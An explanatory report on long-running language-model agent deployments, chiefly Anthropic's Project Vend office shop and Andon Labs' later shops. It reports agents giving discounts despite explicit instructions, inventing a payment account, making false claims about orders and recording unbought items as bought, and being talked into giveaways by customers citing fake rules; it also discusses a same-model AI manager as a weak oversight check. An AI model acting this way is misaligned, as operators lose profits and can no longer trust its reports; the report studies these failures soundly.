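# Month-long deployments of language-model agents: Project Vend, AI Village and similar runs

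## What is a month-long agent deployment, and why run one?

A month-long agent deployment is a trial in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, runs a real activity for weeks or months. The activity might be a shop, a café or a charity fundraiser. The model chooses what to do next, software carries out the choice and reports the result back to the model, and people do the physical work. Anthropic's *Project Vend* report describes one of the earliest examples. In 2025 the company, which develops the Claude models, let one of them run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. It worked with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI models by having them run businesses and has since opened a shop and a café managed by AI. AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025, gives a group of models computers, a shared chat and a new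 project every few weeks.

### How a text model comes to act

A language model takes in a prompt and produces text that could follow it, based on a probability distribution over possible continuations. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, every call to the model starts from scratch. The prompt therefore has to contain anything the model should take into account. Its maximum length, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are fragments of text about four characters long. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a limit of 128,000 tokens.

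An agent is a language model run in a loop. Backlund and Petersson (2025) describe the simplest version in *Vending-Bench*, the simulated vending business that preceded the live shop, in which the model calls a tool, sees the result, and calls another. A tool is any function the surrounding program can execute, such as sending an email or changing a price. The model only writes a request in an agreed format, and the program carries it out. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, includes the loop, the instructions, the tools, the stored notes and any reminders.

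One cycle in the office shop went roughly like this. The program assembled a prompt, with fixed instructions at the top. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also gave addresses, the capacity of the machine and the hourly fee that Andon Labs charged for physical work. Recent messages followed, perhaps an employee asking on Slack, the office chat, for a particular drink. The model replied with a request for a web search. The program ran the search, added the results to the history and called the model again with the longer text, and this time the model might produce an email to a wholesaler. (In the first phase the email tool reached only Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler without telling the model.)

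The history grows with each step, so the scaffold eventually has to drop some of it. In most Vending-Bench experiments, it passed only the last 30,000 tokens to the model. Long histories also increase token use. A typical Vending-Bench run used about 25 million tokens over at most 2,000 messages, presumably because each call sends the recent history through the model again.

Stored memory makes up for some of the loss. The office shop's agent had tools for keeping notes, which Anthropic considered necessary because the full record of the business would have overwhelmed the context window. AI Village began with a simpler system, which Adam Binksmith, who founded the website AI Digest and runs the Village, described in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *The AI Village*. After a chat message or a session at the computer, the model could add a line to a running text. When the text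 got too long, the same model condensed it and could rewrite entries that had turned out to be false. Binksmith's team deliberately kept the scaffold simple because they expected that one tuned to GPT-4o would hamper the stronger models that came later. As a result, the memory depends on how well the model chooses what to keep.

### An order placed on Monday

Suppose a customer asks for ginger beer on Monday. The agent finds a supplier, orders 24 bottles for $36, promises the customer a price of $2.50 a bottle and learns that the order will arrive on Thursday. Over the next two days it handles a hundred other messages, and Monday's exchange drops out of the context window. On Thursday the agent gets an email confirming that the 24 bottles were delivered. Its prompt now contains the standing instructions and Thursday's messages, but not who wanted the ginger beer or what it cost.

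A good note would fill the gap if the agent wrote it on Monday and opens it on Thursday. An agent with no record of the order may buy another 24 bottles on Tuesday. If the unit cost is missing, it may sell the drinks at a dollar. If the delivery date is missing, it may tell the customer on Wednesday that the drinks are already in the fridge. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) attributes some of its agents' false statements, such as those about the status of special orders, to a context window that no longer held the right information or to an agent that failed to check with a tool.

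Reasons are harder to preserve than facts. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on months of programming work with AI agents, reports that when software summarises old context, "the plan survives, the *why* does not." In the shop, a note that reads "reorder ginger beer weekly" could easily remain after the only person who drank it had lost interest.

Some effects of an agent's actions last even if it keeps no notes. The bottles stay in the fridge and the $36 stays spent, and an agent that can check its balance can see the money is gone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore distinguishes several kinds of persistence, including work that can pause and resume, stored observations, lasting changes to the world, and authority, meaning credentials that remain valid after the occasion for which someone granted them. A supplier account still works on Thursday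 even if the agent has forgotten why it opened it, so the paper treats lasting permission as a different kind of risk from lasting memory.

The model computes nothing between calls, so an email, a chat message or a timer has to trigger each new cycle. For the shop's second phase, described in Anthropic's follow-up report on *Project Vend* (2025), the team added a tool that let the agent set itself reminders. Andon Labs also sends its agents a scheduled daily message asking them to reflect on their goals and actions. The firm does this mainly to see the agents' reasoning, but the message may well also help keep them on their goals, and someone who observed only the shop couldn't tell whether it did.

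### A month on the clock

"The agent ran for a month" can refer to elapsed time, which is how long the deployment has been going, or to active hours, when the agent's loop was running. The two differ widely in AI Village. The project numbers its days by the calendar, so 31 December 2025 was day 274. But Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the agents worked two hours each weekday in spring, three in summer and four to five in autumn. That adds up to roughly 600 hours, about a tenth of the elapsed time. On the Village's public timeline, AI Digest listed eleven days of work on a puzzle game as 44 agent hours, or four hours a day.

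METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, popularised a separate measure called task horizon. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need ten minutes.

Running a shop for a month does not require a month-long task horizon, because hardly any single job in it is long. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post by the AI manager of Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, mentions dozens of decisions a day on pricing, stock orders, staff schedules, the website and social media. This is the agent's own account and should carry limited weight, though the mix of jobs is what one would expect of any small shop. A person could do most of these jobs in minutes. They are hard to do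 well over a month because they all draw on the same money and shelf space and have to be consistent with the same promises.

Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions a day for 30 days and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the rest. It will make about twelve mistakes, and its chance of making none is 0.99 to the power of 1,200, or about six in a million. Human shopkeepers don't work without mistakes for a month either. A business can survive a dozen mistakes if someone notices and corrects them, but it gets into trouble when one mistake causes others, as when the agent uses a wrong cost in its notes to set the price of every later sale.

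The AI Village goals, which ran for 20 to 80 hours each, look more like single long projects. But the agents worked in separate computer sessions with notes in between, and nobody defined success in advance, so the results cannot be converted into a task horizon.

### Why anyone runs them

Most benchmarks pose a fixed problem and score the answer. Tekofsky complains that such tests leave out what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and an open-ended goal, including how it handles ambiguity, what it does when stuck and whether it invents facts. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) similarly points out that research settings usually limit how much context an agent faces, whereas in real use context accumulates and changes as users revise their preferences and new information comes in.

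The economic reason for a month-long deployment is to test whether models can work for days or weeks without human intervention, which Anthropic argued their usefulness depends on. Anthropic considered a small shop a good preliminary test because the business is simple. Backlund and Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, had made much the same argument for their simulation. METR had already found that models gain less than people do from extra time on very complex research tasks. If the individual jobs are easy and the agent still fails over a long run, the more likely cause is trouble keeping its work consistent over time, not the difficulty of the jobs.

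Another reason to run these deployments is to study risk. Earning money and managing resources are ordinary business skills, but many accounts of how an AI system could do serious harm also depend on them. Anthropic's report mentions people who might use such agents to finance their activities and, in the longer term, AI systems that acquire resources without human oversight. In an Observer article, Andon Labs' founders also argue that AI-run businesses are coming regardless, and that they would rather run the first ones themselves, with every interaction monitored. The firm's own interest makes this argument harder to accept, since Petersson describes its vision in the same article as automating "every part of the organization".

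The deployments also fall short of their rationale because they are not really unsupervised. In August 2025 Andon Labs could still monitor almost every customer interaction by hand, and human review stopped at least one email before it went out. Even in the second phase, Anthropic withheld a payment interface from its shop agent so that a person had to approve purchases. The runs therefore provide indirect evidence about weeks of unsupervised work. Tekofsky also calls the Village an existence proof, which can show that a behaviour happens but not how often.

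### The main runs

| Run | Start | Operator | Models | Goal | Active hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | Early 2025 (under way by 31 March) | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Make a profit from an office shop without going bankrupt | No set hours reported; some activity overnight |
| Project Vend, phase two | Later in 2025 | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | The same, later with shops in New York and London too | No set hours reported; some activity overnight |
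| AI Village | April 2025 | Sage (AI Digest) | At first GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; 19 models by December 2025 | A new open-ended goal every one to four weeks | 2 hours per weekday at first, 4 to 5 by late 2025 |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | April 2026 (opening) | Andon Labs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Turn a profit from a street-front shop | No figure reported |
| Andon Café, Stockholm | 18 April 2026 | Andon Labs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 | Run a café profitably | No figure reported |

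Anthropic kept changing the set-up throughout Project Vend and says that no clean break separates its two phases. Hindustan Times' *Bot on earth?* covers Sage, the British non-profit behind AI Village, and the four models the project started with. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that shop's profit goal.

Business Today (2026) gives the café's starting date, and Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes its goal. The café's agent had wider duties than a vending machine requires, including permits, the menu, suppliers and recruitment (Euronews, 2026). Petersson (2026) reported the change of model in Stockholm in a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*.

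### The question behind the runs

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Many then use outcome-based reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the final result, and training makes the steps that led to good results more likely, whatever those steps were. The method suits tasks that a computer can check quickly, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Running a shop for a month produces only one final result, so a model would learn very slowly this way.

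Anthropic did not train a special shopkeeping model for either phase of Project Vend, though its first report suggested that reinforcement learning on business decisions might eventually help. Petersson now uses his simulation partly to study whether heavy training on long coding tasks also makes models better at running a business. The live deployments raise the broader question of whether models trained mostly on shorter tasks can pursue a goal for weeks when a scaffold links their steps, and if so, how much of the success is due to the model rather than the software and people around it.

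In this report, coherence means sticking to a goal and earlier commitments, and keeping an accurate picture of the situation, over a long run. Agency means choosing actions to reach a goal, pursuing it despite setbacks and correcting course without being told to. Philosophers and engineers also use "agency" in stricter and looser senses.

Neither definition specifies where the goal has to be kept. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes goal consistency as maintaining and refining an explicit representation of the task over time. In the office shop, the scaffold handled part of this by putting the instruction to make profits at the start of the prompt. The agent didn't have to remember its goal, but it still had to act on it when a customer on Slack asked for a discount.

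## How did Claude lose money running an office shop in 2025?

Claudius, Anthropic's name for the agent in its office shop, lost money by granting many requests for discounts, selling metal cubes for less than they cost and giving some goods away. TIME reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800. The fall took about five weeks, based on Anthropic's chart of the shop's net worth, which runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025 according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. The shop did better later. Petersson, who is a co-founder of Andon Labs and so not a neutral judge, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that six months on it had become "a bit boring".

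### A fridge, some baskets and an iPad

The shop consisted of a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Its instructions limited stock to about ten products per slot in the machine and about thirty of each product in storage. Anthropic also told Claude it could sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks.

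Claudius could search the web, keep notes, send emails and change the prices on the iPad. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius wasn't told this.

Claudius researched products on the real web but bought them from Andon Labs, which helped run the experiment. It never had to win over a supplier who ignored small customers, and its profit margins depended partly on what Andon Labs charged. Anthropic's report doesn't explain how Andon Labs set its prices.

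The customers were also unusual, since nearly all of them worked for Anthropic and started trying to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it. The shop might have lost less money in an ordinary office, but the deployment would have exposed fewer of the agent's weaknesses.

### What Claudius did well

When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It tracked its stock and reordered when something ran low. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. According to TIME, employees tried and failed to buy methamphetamine.

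Claudius also changed the business in response to its customers. After one employee suggested taking pre-orders for special items, Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. Pre-orders are sensible for a small shop because they show that someone wants a product before the shop spends money on it. Anthropic praises both this change and the shop's move into what Claudius called "specialty metal items", which also began with a customer's request. Both changes are good evidence that Claudius could act on a suggestion, but weaker evidence that it could find a better way of making money without one.

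### Where the money went

The metal items began as a joke when an employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a metal about as dense as gold, and colleagues joined in. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes would cost. It then ordered about 40 and sold most at a loss, TIME reported.

Anthropic links the steepest fall in the shop's net worth to its purchase of the cubes. The shop may have lost fairly little on each one. An average loss of $5 on 40 cubes would come to $200, nearly the whole loss for the period, although other sales will have added to the total or offset some of it. The Decoder describes net worth recovering briefly after the cubes, then dropping sharply again as Claudius tried to boost sales.

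Other mistakes lost the shop potential profit. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online in the United States for $15. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. Accepting would have made the shop $85 before delivery and labour, or about two fifths of what it eventually lost.

Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, and it kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to strong demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for Sumo Citrus mandarins. It lowered prices far more readily, letting many customers apply discounts after it had quoted a price, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

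For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an invented account on Venmo, an American payment app. Anthropic gives no figure for payments lost this way. The mistake could have been worse than any bad price, because even a profitable sale brings in nothing if the payment goes elsewhere.

### A discount for almost everyone

Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them questioned the discount, saying that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". The figure was probably a guess, but nearly all of the shop's customers could get the discount.

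Markup is the percentage a shop adds to an item's cost. If an item costs *c* and the markup is *m*, its list price is *c*(1 + *m*). A discount *d* reduces this to *c*(1 + *m*)(1 − *d*). The shop breaks even on the sale when the discounted price equals *c*, so the break-even markup is *m* = *d*/(1 − *d*). For a 25% discount, that is 0.25/0.75, or 33.3%. It is higher than 25% because the discount applies to the list price, which is larger than the cost.

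Take an item that costs the shop $3.00:

| Markup | List price | Price after 25% discount | Profit at list price | Profit after discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3.60 | $2.70 | $0.60 | −$0.30 |
| 33.3% | $4.00 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| 50% | $4.50 | $3.38 | $1.50 | $0.38 |
| 100% | $6.00 | $4.50 | $3.00 | $1.50 |

With a 20% markup, the shop loses 30 cents on every discounted sale, so selling more increases its losses. With a 50% markup, it still makes a profit on each discounted sale, but it has to sell four times as many items to earn what it would without the discount. These figures exclude Andon Labs' hourly fee, which the margin also has to cover.

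The 1% of customers who pay full price make little difference. If they buy as much as everyone else, the average sale brings in 0.99 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 1, or 75.25% of the list price. The break-even markup falls from 33.3% to 32.9%, which takes about a cent off the $4.00 list price. A staff discount normally makes sense when a shop's other customers pay full price, but this shop had almost no other customers, so the discount was in effect a general price cut.

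Claudius could have offset the discount by raising its list prices by a third. Anthropic has not published the shop's usual markup, so outsiders can't work out how much of the loss came from discounts and how much from the cubes.

### Agreeing to stop, then starting again

Claudius replied to the employee's criticism with "You make an excellent point!" and acknowledged that most of its customers were Anthropic staff. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and end discount codes, but it was offering the codes again within days.

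Claudius had seen the problem stated plainly and had announced the right remedy, but it didn't act on that decision when the next customer asked for a discount code. This was a failure of coherence rather than calculation, so it could also happen to an agent that does arithmetic perfectly.

This could have happened in at least two ways. The decision may have dropped out of the context window, and Claudius may have failed to write it down or look it up. Or the decision may still have been available, but the customer's request for a discount had more influence on the next reply. Anthropic doesn't report what the agent's notes contained at that point, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

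Claudius's original agreement to end discounts may also have been less firm than it seemed. It agreed with an employee who argued against discounts, just as it agreed with those who argued for them. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that it often gave way when people appealed to fairness, for instance by complaining that a colleague had received a discount code and they hadn't. If Claudius tended to side with whoever was speaking, its plan to end discounts was perhaps another concession to a customer, and it isn't surprising that it abandoned the plan when other customers wanted discounts.

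### Which explanation fits?

Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests. It thought the agent, Claudius, needed more careful instructions and better tools, including better search and software for tracking customers. It also said learning and memory had been substantial challenges. In its later report, Anthropic again suspected that helpfulness training had caused many of the problems, and wrote that in the first phase Claudius had been "blurting out" low prices and optimistic delivery times.

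One run can establish that Claude Sonnet 3.7, with this scaffold and these customers, made these mistakes. It can't tell how much each cause contributed, because Anthropic did not run a second shop with the same model and customers and only one thing changed. Nor did a person run the same fridge for comparison, so Anthropic's view that Claudius did worse than a human manager rests on what one would expect of a human. (I share the expectation, but nobody measured it.)

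The individual mistakes help narrow down the possible causes. Helpfulness training explains the discounts and free goods well, but it explains the Irn-Bru poorly. The customer wanted to pay $100, so accepting would have been both helpful and profitable, but Claudius didn't accept. The lack of tools can't fully explain the cubes, since Claudius had a search tool and quoted prices without using it. A rule that it must check the cost before quoting might have helped more than a better search engine. Weak memory could explain the return of the discounts and perhaps the invented Venmo account, but not why Claudius left the price of Coke Zero unchanged when a customer had just told it about the free fridge.

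Evidence from other shops strengthens the helpfulness explanation. By August 2025 Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies and tried six models in them. The firm described all its agents as very sycophantic, meaning they went too far to please people, and none had made a meaningful profit. Some gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to. Forgetting is a less likely cause of those discounts, at least if the ban was part of the agents' fixed instructions.

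Andon Labs also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counter exploitative requests. This is consistent with the goal being available to the model but having too little influence on how it responds to customers' requests. The comparison is limited, though, because the machines had the same operator and similar customers, people tried to trick the agents several times a day at every site, and every model had been trained to be a helpful assistant.

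Whether weak memory explains the losses depends on what the term covers. In the earlier simulation, Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents stopped selling when their context window filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day sales stopped and the average day the window filled was only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a predecessor of the model in the office shop, kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. A full window alone is therefore a doubtful explanation, although nine averages are not much data. Weak memory can also mean failing to write a useful note or to read it at the right moment, which can happen even when the window has plenty of room.

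The exact size of the loss may not mean much, because results in the same simulation varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started each of its five runs with $500 and finished with an average net worth of about $2,218, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended at $476. If the office shop's results varied anywhere near as much, a second month with the same model could have ended in a profit or in bankruptcy.

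The closest thing to a second attempt came in late 2025, when Anthropic let The Wall Street Journal try a version of the shop in its newsroom, at first with Claude 3.7 Sonnet again. While only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel, the agent followed its rules strictly. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, to hold a giveaway, and another got it to stop charging altogether by citing a fake company rule. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which it gave away, and the business was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

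The newsroom trial makes it less likely that the generosity in Anthropic's office was a fluke. It doesn't show whether the generosity came from helpfulness or poor memory, because the extra customers both put more pressure on the agent and gave it a much longer history to keep track of.

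## Did newer models, better tools and an AI manager fix the shop?

The office shop went from losing money to making it during 2025, though its agents still agreed to bad deals when customers pushed for them. Anthropic's chart of weekly results shows sharp losses in April and May and steady profits from October, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. By then Claudius had a newer model, better tools, stricter instructions and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Anthropic made all these changes within a few months, so the chart can't show how much each one helped.

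### New tools for old mistakes

Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4. Anthropic also rewrote the agent's instructions and gave it tools aimed at the problems of the first phase, but added no new defences against manipulation.

The tools would have kept track of the ginger beer order in the earlier example. Claudius now had a customer relationship management system, a database for tracking customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Its inventory tool now always showed what the shop had paid, so Claudius would see the cost of $1.50 a bottle when it set the price. Claudius could set a reminder for Thursday's delivery. It could also send the customer a payment link and collect the money before ordering, which protected the shop from people who asked for something and then lost interest.

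A web browser let Claudius open suppliers' sites, check prices and delivery times, and compare sellers. In the first phase it could only run searches.

These tools keep facts in records and display them, so the agent has fewer decisions to make about what to write down and when to look it up. The second shop was therefore more coherent partly because of its scaffold, even though the tools don't improve the model's reasoning.

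Anthropic also added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, because employees elsewhere felt left out. It published profits for all sites combined, so part of any increase may reflect the extra machines. Growth alone can't explain the move from losses to profits, though, because adding machines that sell below cost would increase the losses.

### Which change made the difference?

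To separate the effect of the new model from that of the new tools, Anthropic would have needed at least four shops, one for each pairing of old or new model with old or new tools. It ran only the old model with the old tools, and then the new model with the new tools. The two effects may not simply add up, since a browser is of little use to a model that gets lost on a supplier's website.

An Andon Labs report from 28 August 2025, in the middle of phase two, suggests that Sonnet 4 wasn't enough by itself. The company's seven machines had made more than $14,000 in sales by then, but the company considered none of its agents ready to run a business, even with regular help from its staff.

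In one of the firm's examples, an agent running on Sonnet 4 at an unnamed site launched a "Happy Hour" at which everything cost $1, including special orders, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold $50 of store credit for each dollar. When a customer offered $1,000 for a thousand of these credits, the agent at first offered $1,000 of credit. After the customer told it to redo the maths, it raised the credit to $50,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of that credit.

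The newer model's pricing mistake was much larger than the one with the tungsten cubes, but most of the losses never occurred. The agent reconsidered only after someone asked whether the offer was financially viable. It then sent Andon Labs an alert that put the cost of the goods at about $493,000 against revenue of $40, and cancelled orders.

The timing fits Sonnet 4.5 better, since Anthropic released it at the end of September 2025, just before the steady profits began. But Anthropic was also adjusting the tools and instructions throughout the year, so the timing is only weak evidence that the model was responsible.

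Anthropic says its employees, who were the shop's customers, had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, partly because they had moved on to other tricks. Fewer requests would lead to fewer discounts even if the agent were as easy to persuade as before.

Anthropic also doesn't say whether it calculated the profits after deducting the cost of running the models or the time people spent getting the agents out of trouble with customers, though it acknowledges that the agents needed a great deal of human support. The weekly results are good evidence that the agents, tools and people together had stopped selling at a loss, but they don't show that the agents could have done it alone.

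### Checking before quoting

Anthropic counts required procedures among the changes that helped most. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

Claudius had priced the tungsten cubes without using its search tool, and the new instruction addressed that mistake. The scaffold could include the instruction in every prompt, so Claudius didn't have to write it down and look it up again, as it would have had to do with its own plan to end discount codes.

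The order of events probably matters too, because checking first puts a supplier's price in Claudius's prompt before it writes the quote. If it answers at once, the latest text in the prompt is an eager customer's request.

Yet some of Andon Labs' agents had given discounts despite explicit orders not to. An instruction to check prices may work better because it asks the agent to do more work for a customer, while a ban on discounts requires the agent to disappoint them. A model trained to be helpful may find the price check much easier to follow.

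Anthropic compares the procedures to institutional memory, the rules and checklists that keep an organisation's staff from repeating old mistakes. The comparison is apt, though people at Anthropic supplied much of that memory by working out why the first shop had failed and writing the rule. The only evidence of how much the rule contributed is Anthropic's own judgement, and the company says the research tools also helped a lot.

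The founders of Andon Labs had taken nearly the opposite approach in their simulation. In *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Backlund says they kept its scaffold light because a generally intelligent model shouldn't need a specialised one. Petersson adds that if something as minor as a repeated reminder confuses a model, that helps show how far it is from superintelligence. A light scaffold is better for finding out what a model can do, but it makes sense to add whatever works when a shop has to make a profit.

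### A manager that usually approved

A second agent, Seymour Cash, was given the title of chief executive. Its job was to push Claudius to perform and to stop the careless discounts and gifts of the first phase. It could set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel that Anthropic created for the two agents.

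After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and items given away halved. Seymour also refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. But it approved about eight times as many, which implies more than 800 approvals, or roughly 89% of these requests. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

These percentages don't reveal whether the shop gave away less money overall. Here is an invented week that follows them exactly:

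| Concession | Cost of each | Before Seymour | After Seymour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $1 | 50, costing $50 | 10, costing $10 |
| Free items | $3 | 10, costing $30 | 5, costing $15 |
| Refunds | $4 | 5, costing $20 | 15, costing $60 |
| Store credits | $4 | 5, costing $20 | 10, costing $40 |
| Total | | $120 | $125 |

Discounts almost disappear in this example, but the shop is still $5 worse off. It would be better off if there had been more discounts at the start or if the refunds were cheaper. Anthropic doesn't give the actual amounts. It points out that a discount only reduces or removes the profit on a sale, while a refund or store credit gives up all the revenue, and it suspects the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

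That may be slightly harsh on Seymour. A shop with more sales will normally have more refunds, and some refunds are owed to customers whose orders went wrong. If sales were growing, the fall in discounts was also more impressive than it looks. Still, a manager hired to stop unwise generosity shouldn't approve nine requests in ten unless most of them are good, and Claudius's record in the first phase makes that doubtful.

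Seymour's targets also had problems. In one message, Seymour praised Claudius for $408.75 in revenue and set a third-quarter revenue target of $15,000, although Andon Labs' seven machines had together sold little more than $14,000 of goods by late August. Revenue is also a poor target for this shop, because selling a $3 drink for $2 still raises revenue by $2. In the same message, Seymour put sales so far at $2,649.20 and the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

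Another, more sensible rule in the message banned prices below a 50% margin. Margin is profit as a share of the selling price, so the rule required a markup of at least 100%, which leaves a profit even after the 25% staff discount. Such a rule can protect a shop without requiring good judgement from anyone, as long as the manager doesn't keep granting exceptions.

### Why the same model made a poor supervisor

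Anthropic attributes many of Seymour's weaknesses to sharing an underlying model with Claudius. A second check helps only by catching mistakes the first one misses. Suppose Claudius and a manager would each let through 30% of bad requests. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% get past both, but if they let through exactly the same requests, 30% do, the same as with no manager.

Seymour also received a biased sample of requests. It saw a request only after a customer had persuaded Claudius, or at least got Claudius to ask, and Claudius then described the case in its own words. An argument that has persuaded one copy of a model has a good chance of persuading another.

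Two agents running on the same model can behave differently if they have different instructions, tools or information. Seymour had targets that Claudius lacked, which may be why Seymour did reduce discounts. Having to ask permission also adds a step, and that alone may have stopped some requests. A manager running on a different model might have caught more, though probably not everything, since Andon Labs found the same eagerness to please in all six models it had tried.

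The agents kept to the chain of command, and their judgement was a bigger problem than their obedience. Andon Labs describes one deployment, very likely this one, in which two agents ran daily operations under a third with the title of chief executive. Over several months, Andon Labs saw no operations agent overrule or sidestep the chief executive.

Customers found it easier to interfere with the hierarchy. Claudius held a vote to name the new chief executive, and an employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this without evidence. Someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after the colleague who had proposed "Big Dawg", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to step in and give the job to Seymour.

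### Eternal transcendence

Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find Claudius and Seymour had been exchanging messages all night. They began by discussing the business and drifted into celebrating "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Seymour announced the "ultimate final achievement" of going from nothing to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes, plus an infinite pipeline of sales on four continents. Claudius congratulated Seymour and counted 27 notes among the night's accomplishments.

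A conversation between two agents can escalate because each agent's messages become part of the other's prompt. If one sends lavish praise, the other is likely to reply in kind, which invites even more lavish praise. During the day, a customer's question might interrupt the exchange. At night there was less to bring the conversation back to the shop, and neither agent had reason to find the other's tone strange, since both would have written much the same thing. Anthropic notes a resemblance to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had described in its documentation for Claude 4.

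The agents' language could interfere with their work. Andon Labs reports that in extreme cases agents became so convinced of an emergency that they stopped using their tools efficiently. In its example, a chief executive agent was waiting for staff to process some refunds by hand. After half an hour without a reply, it was writing about a "nuclear" payment apocalypse and the fall of its "empire", and it filled the system with notes and tasks of no practical value. Such notes can make it harder for an agent to find useful information later, such as a delivery date.

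Firmer instructions eventually stopped most of the nightly conversations. The fix again came from people, and neither agent appears to have noticed the problem.

### Why the merchandise agent did better

Anthropic also added Clothius, an agent that made branded T-shirts, hats, socks and other goods to order. It had tools for placing images on objects and buying the finished products. Its bestseller was a stress ball with Anthropic's logo, and The Decoder reports that the ball sold at a margin of more than 40%. Hats with the shop's own brand, "Vendings and Stuff", sold at a loss of about 50%, and Anthropic isn't sure why they were so cheap.

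Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius took over a set of tasks from Claudius, so each agent had fewer orders to track and less unrelated history in its prompt. Seymour, by contrast, reviewed decisions that Claudius had already considered.

A later trial supports this explanation. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tried Vendo, an Andon Labs agent tasked with buying supplies for the event. According to Lichtenberg, it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in at once, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything in a rush the night before, so the goods barely arrived in time. Petersson said the agent does very well with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

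But merchandise may also be an easier business. Customers can compare the price of a Coke Zero with the price across the street, or with a free one from a fridge, but nobody else sells an Anthropic stress ball. Goods made to order also don't sit unsold on a shelf. Clothius even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, though this became much easier after people at Andon Labs decided to buy a laser etching machine, which let them add logos in-house.

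### Four hundred pounds of onions

A product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree to a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Seymour responded enthusiastically and found a supplier quoting $0.50 to $0.80 a pound. It took the midpoint of $0.65 and proposed a contract for 400 pounds, worth $260. The engineer would buy the onions from someone else in January, and one side would then pay the other the difference between the market price and $0.65 a pound.

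If the January price is *p* dollars a pound, the shop gains 400 × (0.65 − *p*). A negative result is a loss.

| January price per pound | Engineer's cost at market | Payment between the parties | Engineer's final cost | Shop's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays shop $60 | $260 | +$60 |
| $0.65 | $260 | None | $260 | $0 |
| $0.80 | $320 | Shop pays engineer $60 | $260 | −$60 |

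The engineer would pay $260 whatever the market price, so the shop would take on all the risk. It wouldn't own any onions that could gain value and offset its losses if the price rose. The most it could earn was $260, if onions became free, but its losses had no limit. At $1.30 a pound it would lose $260, and at higher prices it would lose more. Seymour asked for no fee for taking this risk, and it based its price of $0.65 a pound on current quotes, without a forecast for January.

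This works like a futures contract because the parties agree today on a price for a commodity at a later date, and each gains or loses as the market moves. The comparison holds even if nobody delivers any onions, since many futures contracts settle in cash. In stricter usage, a futures contract is standardised and traded on an exchange, so a private deal like this one would not be called one.

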